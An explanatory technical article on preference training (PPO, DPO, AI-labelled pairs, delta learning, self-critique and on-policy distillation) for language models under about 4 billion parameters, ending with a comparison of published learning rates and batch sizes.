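# Preference Training for Small Language Models, and Whether Large-Model Recipes Transfer Down

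## What preference training is and what a recipe fixes

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled, and it becomes more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Developers use preference training for qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as helpfulness, tone and caution. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits preference training with much of ChatGPT's early success.

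A recipe is the full set of choices behind such a run: the order of the stages, the data, the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) and a few numerical settings. Most published recipes come from models with at least 7 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training changes. People who train a smaller model, perhaps to run on a laptop or a single graphics card, usually start with one of these recipes, though it is not obvious that they should.

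### From pretraining to preferences

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a large body of text. The resulting model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective, but counts only errors on the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to reply rather than to imitate users.

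SFT shows a model what to write but not what to avoid, while preference pairs show it both. OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for later work. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. In each pair, the better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

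A language model, called an AI labeller, can judge which answer is better in place of the contractors. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) presents this as a response to the limits of human annotation. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for training directly on pairs now have AI labels.

Ouyang and colleagues used their pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the SFT model with its last layer changed to output a single score instead of next-token probabilities. They then trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The language model repeatedly writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule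 that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model and its actions are tokens.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The policy generates no text during training.

### The three formulas

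PPO and DPO share an assumption about where the labels come from. Suppose that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. To train a reward model, one replaces the hidden score in the formula with the model's output $r_\phi(x,y)$ and adjusts the model's weights $\phi$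 to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

PPO then needs something to maximise. The reward alone would be a poor target, and the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

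Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy generates. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$, and the dot in the formula stands for all possible answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

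Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that moves away from its starting model. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it saw in training, so a policy that moves too far may get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation, in which the training score rises while true quality falls.

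DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For any reward, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

That is, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$, the total over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because the possible answers are far too many. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, as $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, this leaves the DPO loss:

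$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (winner and loser), and the average runs over the pairs in $D$. Each fraction is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose the policy then becomes $e^2$ times more likely to give the chosen answer and $e^3$ times less likely to give the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms is then 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47.

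Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly, and almost none to pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. The loss can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses more probability. Lambert says this happens often, but that nobody has established its practical effect.

### What each setting does

The learning rate scales every change to the weights. A rate that is too high damages what the model learned earlier, and one that is too low leaves the model close to where it began. Rates tend to fall from one training stage to the next. Lambert puts the usual SFT rate one to two orders of magnitude below the pretraining rate and cites the Allen Institute for AI's open model family OLMo 2, which used $3\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ for SFT. The default for DPO in Rafailov and colleagues'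 experiments is lower still, at $1\times10^{-6}$.

Batch size is the number of pairs in one update. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right direction and so allows a higher learning rate, a relationship Lambert calls the linear scaling rule. It also means fewer updates from the same data. At Rafailov and colleagues' default batch size of 64, a dataset of 64,000 pairs yields 1,000 updates per pass; at 256, it yields 250. Someone who copies a learning rate but changes the batch size to suit different hardware changes both the noise in each update and the number of updates.

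Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from zero, which keeps the earliest updates small. Rafailov and colleagues spread it over 150 updates. That number does not transfer well between datasets of different sizes, because 150 updates of 64 pairs use 9,600 pairs, which is a small fraction of a large dataset but nearly all of one with 10,000.

A model trained for more passes over the data fits the examples more closely but risks memorising them. The number of passes varies by stage. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over their SFT examples, while Lambert says reward models are commonly trained for only one to avoid overfitting.

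In both PPO and DPO, a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model. PPO subtracts an explicit penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference. DPO has no separate penalty term, so β instead scales the gap between the two answers inside the loss. With a smaller β, the answers must move further apart before the loss levels off. The learning rate also influences how far the model ends up from its start. Roughly, β determines where the best policy lies, while the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far towards it a run gets. Rafailov and colleagues varied β by task, using 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

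A recipe must also specify which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which saves memory but restricts the kinds of changes training can make.

### What counts as small

Researchers do not agree on the maximum size of a small language model. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) defines small models as those with millions to a few hundred million parameters. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) lists earlier definitions, including 1 to 20 billion parameters and "10 to 100 times smaller" than the largest models of the day. It uses a ceiling of 7 billion parameters, as a practical limit for running a model locally. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) sets the limit at 8 gigabytes of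 memory, which holds 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

From here on, "small" means below about 4 billion parameters, and models of 7 to 8 billion are the usual comparison. Preference training methods were first developed partly on small models. Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion. It is less certain whether recipes that later developers tuned at 7 billion and above also work on small models.

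### Why a recipe might not transfer down

Whether DPO or PPO still improves a model of 1 billion parameters is a separate question from whether the learning rate and β that worked best at 8 billion still work best at 1 billion. Comparing the finished model with its own SFT starting point answers the first question. The second takes more work, because one has to run the same grid of settings at both sizes, check whether the settings rank in the same order, and measure how much worse the small model does with the larger model's best settings than with its own.

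Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, distinguish the method from its settings in this way. They also observe that developers generally reuse settings across related models, assuming that the settings carry over, though this has rarely been tested systematically. The distinction matters most when a run on a small model fails, because the cause may be settings taken from a larger model rather than the method itself.

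Large-model recipes could work poorly on small models for several reasons, all of them hypotheses until someone measures them. The simplest is limited capacity. A small model has fewer layers and narrower internal representations, so each weight probably serves more purposes, and an update that improves the model's tone may make it worse at arithmetic. If so, a small model should lose more on other tasks for the same amount of drift, and should need gentler settings. But one could equally argue that a small model needs larger steps to learn a subtle distinction at all, so capacity alone does not predict whether the learning rate should go up or down.

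A small model is usually also a weaker starting point, and Lambert holds that preference training needs a strong one. He sees lighter post-training largely as a way to draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. PPO needs a strong start because it can reinforce only answers that the policy writes, and if those are all bad, the reward model can only pick among bad answers. A weak start may also shift the best β, because staying near the reference model is less useful when that model is poor. To separate the effect of a weak start from that of capacity, an experimenter could hold the size fixed and vary the quality of the SFT stage.

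Poor answers may also be hard to rank. When two answers have nearly equal scores, the Bradley-Terry probability is near 50% and the label is nearly random. If a weak model wrote the answers, most pairs could have labels like this. The same problem would affect the final evaluation if a judge model found little difference between versions trained with different settings. Mahadik and colleagues raise this possibility for the smallest model they train, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

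Developers can avoid weak pairs by taking the answers from larger models, but the small model may then train on text it would be very unlikely to produce. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO procedure samples both answers from the reference model. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data. A small model may still not get close enough. If both answers in a pair are very improbable for it, DPO can widen the gap between their probabilities while barely changing what the model writes.

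Lambert reports a rival theory, delta learning, that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently paired chosen answers from a model of 32 billion parameters with rejected answers from one of 0.6 billion. If the theory is right, a small model could learn from such pairs even though it couldn't write the better answers itself.

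## What to take from a larger model: comparisons, answers or token probabilities

A larger model is usually available to label preference pairs, write answers for the small model to imitate, or supply its probabilities for every next token. This choice comes before setting the learning rate and β, because it determines what the training data look like and whether the small model needs its own preference stage.

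The options differ in how much information each example carries. A label that only marks the better of two answers carries at most one bit. A written answer of 300 tokens gives the small model 300 tokens to predict, and token probabilities add the larger model's estimate for every alternative token at each position. More information per example does not guarantee a better result, since a small model may be unable to reproduce the larger model's behavior.

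### Labelling pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI labels with human ones on the same tasks in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave an AI labeller instructions, a prompt and two candidate answers, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". These were rescaled to sum to 1, giving a soft label, such as 60% to 40%, that shows how strongly the labeller preferred one answer. Asking the labeller to write out its reasoning first usually raised its agreement with people. Worked examples in the prompt helped it judge harmlessness but not summaries, where eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

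The team then trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels. They used each to train XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model in the study, with an algorithm related to PPO but simpler. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries over those from the SFT model 71% of the time with AI labels and 73% with human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between AI and human labels was not statistically significant on either task.

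Those AI labels came from the largest model, L. Smaller labellers agreed with people less often, and the order of the answers swayed them more. These are the figures for summaries:

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Picked the same position after the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. The figures also slightly overstate agreement, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident. When XS chose the same position even after the answers were swapped, it chose the second position 99% of the time. To correct for this, the team queried the labeller twice per pair, with the answers in both orders, and averaged the results. Averaging removes the bias but can't show which answer is better if the labeller responded only to position.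 If it gives 90% to the second position both times, the label comes out at 50:50.

Even so, XS was a usable labeller for a policy of its own size. Judges preferred the policy trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for L's labels, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). RL-trained models tend to write longer summaries, which judges tend to like, and both figures fell to 59% once the team corrected for length. One plausible reason XS's labels were usable is that a reward model learns from thousands of labels, so random errors partly cancel.

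Label quality may still matter. In another comparison from the same work, only the labeller's prompt changed between two sets of labels. Their agreement differed by about 2 points, and the better set produced a significantly better policy. This is hard to reconcile with a 15-point gap between labellers making no clear difference. Each result rests on a single pair of policies writing short summaries. The paper also identifies the models by size name rather than parameter count, so it isn't clear whether XS has fewer than 4 billion parameters.

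The same team also tried dropping the reward model. The labeller rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each score. With XS as the rater, judges preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% with a reward model. For helpful dialogue, the rater and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy. The drawback is that the labeller has to run on every answer the policy generates.

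For general chat, a broader task than summarization, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a dataset that many later projects have reused. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public sources and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to write answers. The pool included several sizes of the same model families, so that a family's style would not indicate the quality of an answer. GPT-4 scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs.

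Scoring answers together gives the labeller a common standard, without which scores can mislead. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two answers conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI labellers. Cui and colleagues saw a milder effect. Their reward model was 62.0% accurate on a set of human preferences outside the training data when trained on overall scores that GPT-4 gave one answer at a time, and 65.2% accurate when trained on scores that GPT-4 gave to the answers together for each of four qualities. They could not tell whether the joint scoring or the split into four qualities made the difference.

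A developer who has to use a modest labeller can also add steps before the labeller judges. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter labeller first answers the prompt itself, then criticises the candidate answers by comparing them with its own, and then chooses between them. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model on a set of labelled pairs, then uses it to label a larger unlabelled set.

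Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs about $0.06, less than a tenth of their estimate for a human one. They assumed GPT-4's 2023 prices and two queries per pair, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. At that rate, 60,000 labels would cost around $3,400.

### Answers to imitate

In imitation, the developer sends prompts to the larger model, called the teacher, and runs SFT on its answers, so nothing has to be judged. This is also cheaper than labelling when the answers are short, though long reasoning answers would cost more than labels. An average UltraFeedback prompt has 185 tokens and an average answer has 305, so at the same 2023 prices one answer would cost about $0.024, less than half as much as a label. A label costs more because the labeller has to read both answers, and in Lee and colleagues' procedure it reads them twice.

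If a larger model's answers are cheap to collect and rich in information, preference labels need to offer a benefit that the answers don't. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argued that many published recipes had not shown such a benefit. The paper noted that popular SFT datasets contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels in the next stage came from the stronger GPT-4. A model could therefore improve in the preference stage simply because it was learning from a stronger teacher.

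To test this, the team trained base models from several families with two pipelines that used the same prompts. The first ran SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%. The second ran only SFT, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. In the first pipeline, DPO raised win rates over SFT alone, often by more than 10 points. But the second pipeline matched or beat the first for every base model. When the first pipeline also started from GPT-4's answers, its DPO stage added little or nothing. The team found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

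The set-up should have favoured AI feedback, since the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the finished models, using the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Preference training only reweights answers the student already gives, so an answer it almost never gives stays rare, whereas imitation moves probability directly to the teacher's answers.

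This argument should apply more strongly to a small model, because the gap to the teacher is wider. But it also depends on the student being able to copy the teacher, which small models may be worse at. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after training students of 0.5 billion parameters and up on the outputs of large and small teachers, such as Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. A developer with a 1-billion-parameter student therefore has reason to try a moderately capable teacher as well as the strongest one available.

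The best reply to Sharma and colleagues is an experiment without a stronger teacher. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model whose SFT data already included answers by people and by GPT-4o. They ran DPO on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote every chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. The 8-billion model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. It also improved more from DPO with the 3-billion model's answers as the chosen ones than from SFT on answers from the 72-billion Qwen2.5 model.

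Geng and colleagues concede that the last comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, since the student had already been fine-tuned on strong answers and may have had less to gain from more SFT. The two studies also used different benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 or Claude preferred a model's replies, while most of the 11 benchmarks in the later work have fixed answers or checks. Still, introducing a stronger teacher late in training cannot explain a gain of 6 points from models no better than the student.

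The two findings are compatible if we treat Sharma and colleagues' result as a rule about baselines. When the SFT answers come from a weaker model than the labeller, the developer should first try better SFT answers, which takes fewer resources than adding a preference stage. A preference stage then has to improve on the model trained on those better answers. Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI feedback, because people find it easier to compare good answers than to write them. They also trained no model below 7 billion parameters.

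### Who should write the pairs

Geng and colleagues' result supports the delta learning theory, and they also tested it on a student of 3 billion parameters. They filtered UltraFeedback to remove answers by models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained that model and its 8-billion-parameter relative in two ways: by SFT on the chosen answers alone, and by DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

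| Student | Before | After SFT on chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both students got worse when they imitated weaker models but improved when they learned from the contrast between weak answers. The small student gained 1.2 points from the contrast and the large one 0.6. Two students are too few to establish a trend with size, but the method still worked at 3 billion parameters.

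A simpler experiment shows how DPO can exaggerate a difference between chosen and rejected answers. The 3-billion-parameter model initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs favored more headings but set no limit on the number. A model can also exaggerate length or formatting if the chosen answers are consistently longer or more heavily formatted than the rejected ones.

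Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the theory for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Represent the student, the two models that supply the labels and the perfect model as directions in space. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the chosen source and the rejected source make with the perfect model, so that a higher value means a more accurate model. Training pushes the student along the difference between the two sources. The part of that difference that points towards the perfect model is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen source is the better one, however poor both are. The student improves if

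$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\, s \;>\; 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the sources push the student further into its existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles and $s$ is close to zero. The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ is larger for a weaker student, which is mildly encouraging for small models. On the other hand, a student and sources from the same model family may share errors, and then $s$ need not be small. The theorem does not cover language models or the full DPO loss, so it supports the intuition without predicting results for any particular student.

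To test how far apart in quality the chosen and rejected answers should be, the team built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model's answer was always the chosen one. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The 8-billion-parameter student improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion model, which was much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than the gap alone would predict.

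Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32-billion or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student's probabilities fell for both chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than anything the student writes, lowering the probability of the rejected one teaches the student to avoid good behaviour. If so, small students are at greater risk, because more of the available models are far better than they are. The pairing used for SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 avoids this risk by using weak rejected answers.

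Building pairs by model size also removes the need for a labeller. Tülu 3's developers paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o's judgements. Geng and colleagues instead assumed that the 3-billion-parameter model's answer was better than the 1.5-billion one's, and GPT-4o's judgements matched that assumption on 80.5% of pairs. The same student averaged 63.4 when trained on their dataset and 63.0 when trained on Tülu 3's original data, and their dataset took about 6% as much computation to generate. The dataset worked about as well on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT.

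The other option is to sample both answers from the small model, as in the original DPO procedure. The available comparisons do not show much benefit from this. Sharma and colleagues got better models by pairing a teacher's answer with the student's than by pairing two of the student's. They also trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs of each other's answers. Llama reached a win rate of 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither difference is clear.

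The 20-point gap between the two students, by contrast, stayed the same whichever pairs they trained on. Both had the same number of parameters, so the gap reflects the quality of the base model rather than its size. When choosing a small model to train, the base model therefore matters more than the source of the pairs, at least at 7 billion parameters. None of these experiments tested the swap on a student below 4 billion parameters, which might find other models' pairs harder to learn from.

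### Letting the small model correct itself

A small model can also produce its own training data by criticising and rewriting its answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the procedure. The model answers a harmful request, criticises the answer against a written principle, and revises it. Developers fine-tune the model on the revisions, then sample pairs of answers from it and have an AI labeller choose the less harmful answer in each pair. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal, fine-tuning on the revisions works only if they score higher than the original answers. A model too weak to revise well would train on its own mistakes.

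Anthropic used a model of about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the process with Llama 3 8B, using about 10,000 revised conversations for SFT and 5,000 pairs for DPO. GPT-4o labelled the pairs, so Llama corrected itself only in the SFT stage. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. The score fell by one point in the second turn and by 0.2 in the first.

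The trained model also began repeating polite closing lines at the end of an answer, wishing the user a great day several times in a row. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis, and calls it model collapse. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but trained only one model. The 52-billion-parameter model in the original work had different data and a different training method, so comparing the two cannot show whether size made the difference. Zhang proposes cleaning the revisions before training, perhaps with another model. That would be easy to try, and if it worked, it would suggest a problem with the data more than a limit on small models.

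Other evidence suggests that the model family matters a good deal. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by prompting alone. They first disabled each model's tendency to refuse, then asked it to answer 90 harmful prompts, critique its answers and revise them. The two models built on Llama removed much of the harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice harm in their answers, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

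Disabling refusals complicates the comparison because it damaged some models more than others. Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgements dropped from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while Llama 3.1's barely changed. Qwen2.5 may therefore have failed as a critic because of this damage.

Self-critique is difficult for larger models as well. *Double-Checker* (2025) prompted two reasoning models to criticise their own solutions to competition maths problems. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in only 8.5% of cases. Revising raised their scores by just 1.6 and 0.8 points respectively. Problems of harm or tone may be easier to spot than errors in maths. Still, a developer who wants to use self-critique on a model of 1 or 3 billion parameters should first read a sample of the revisions to check that they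 are better than the originals. It may be safer to have a small model judge answers, since Lee and colleagues did get an improvement from a model that rated its own.

### Copying token probabilities

Distillation on token probabilities, unlike SFT on written answers, trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position. In the off-policy form, the text comes from the teacher. In the on-policy form the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token along the way, so the student gets corrections on the kind of text that it actually produces. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written, the usual on-policy objective is

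$$\min_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

This is closer to preference training than it looks. Take PPO's objective and set β to 1 and the reward to $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

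On-policy distillation amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher's probabilities as the reward. If the teacher has been through preference training, the student can learn the resulting behavior without training on preference pairs itself. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses this connection to push students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters further in the teacher's direction. It also tries different reference models in the reward, including the teacher before its own reinforcement learning.

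*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describe distillation as the standard route for the small models in two families from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest Qwen3 models go through four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT on long worked solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. More SFT, so that the model can answer with or without visible reasoning.
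4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction-following.

The small models instead train first on the teachers' outputs and then, on-policy, on the teachers' token probabilities. SmolLM 3's developers, by contrast, trained their small model directly on preference pairs.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distillation gives small models better scores than the four stages do, with a tenth of the GPU hours. Distilled models solve more problems at the first attempt and more at least once in 64 attempts. The second measure matters for any later reinforcement learning, which needs some correct answers to reinforce. The GPU hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba already had its teachers, and other developers can download one, but a developer who wants a behaviour that no available teacher has would need to train a teacher first.

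*Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a recipe for a student at the top of the small range. The teacher has 30 billion parameters and the student has 4 billion. The student first trains on 20,000 solutions written by a teacher, with a loss that combines ordinary SFT with probability matching. It then writes four answers to each of 50,000 other prompts and trains on the teacher's probabilities for them. The teacher has to run over 200,000 answers during training, so the hardware must fit both models. The teacher and student in all these experiments are Qwen3 models. Matching probabilities token by token is easiest when the two models share a vocabulary, and it requires probabilities that providers of closed models may not offer.

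Studies have compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning in models below 4 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a new variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10% to over 41% within 150 updates. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a problem against one another, reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. The distilled student had the advantage of an 8-billion-parameter teacher already trained with GRPO on the task.

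Ordinary on-policy distillation was less reliable with a smaller student. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved at first, collapsed midway through training, then recovered but still finished below its teacher. The new variant avoided the collapse and finished above the teacher's score of 64.5%. A developer copying a distillation recipe to a model of this size should save checkpoints throughout the run rather than rely on the last one.

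In each of these tests a program could check whether the answer was right, and Qwen3's efficiency figures are also based on the share of problems solved. None of these results measures whether a small student learns its teacher's tone, caution or helpfulness as readily as its mathematics. The objective treats all tokens alike, so nothing in the algebra implies a difference, but maths scores can't confirm that. A developer who distils instead of using preference training would need to compare the student with a DPO-trained version on open-ended answers.

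## Setting the learning rate and batch size

Developers usually copy the learning rate and batch size from a larger model's recipe. In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) applied Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open post-training recipe, to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and concluded that a small model may need a higher learning rate relative to its batch size than a large one. If that is right, the values published for large models do not transfer to small ones.

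### Published values and where they came from

The table below compares SmolTulu's settings with Tülu 3's, as Alrashed reports them, and with several others. The Qwen3 values come from Mahadik and colleagues. The values for Mistral and IBM's Granite models come from *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), which studied SFT on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The fifth column gives the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a multiple of Tülu 3 8B's ratio at the same stage.

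| Model | Stage | Learning rate | Batch size | Rate ÷ batch (Tülu 3 8B = 1) | Basis for the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolTulu 1.7B, high ratio | SFT | $9\times10^{-5}$ | 8 | 288 | Grid on a 135-million-parameter model |
| SmolTulu 1.7B, low ratio | SFT | $3.1\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | 2.5 | Closer to Tülu 3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | SFT | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 6 | Five rates tried at every size |
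| Granite 7B | SFT | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 3,840 | 0.13 | Rates and batch sizes tried on this model |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 3,840 | 0.007 | Rates and batch sizes tried on this model |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 128 | 1 | Developers' own experiments |
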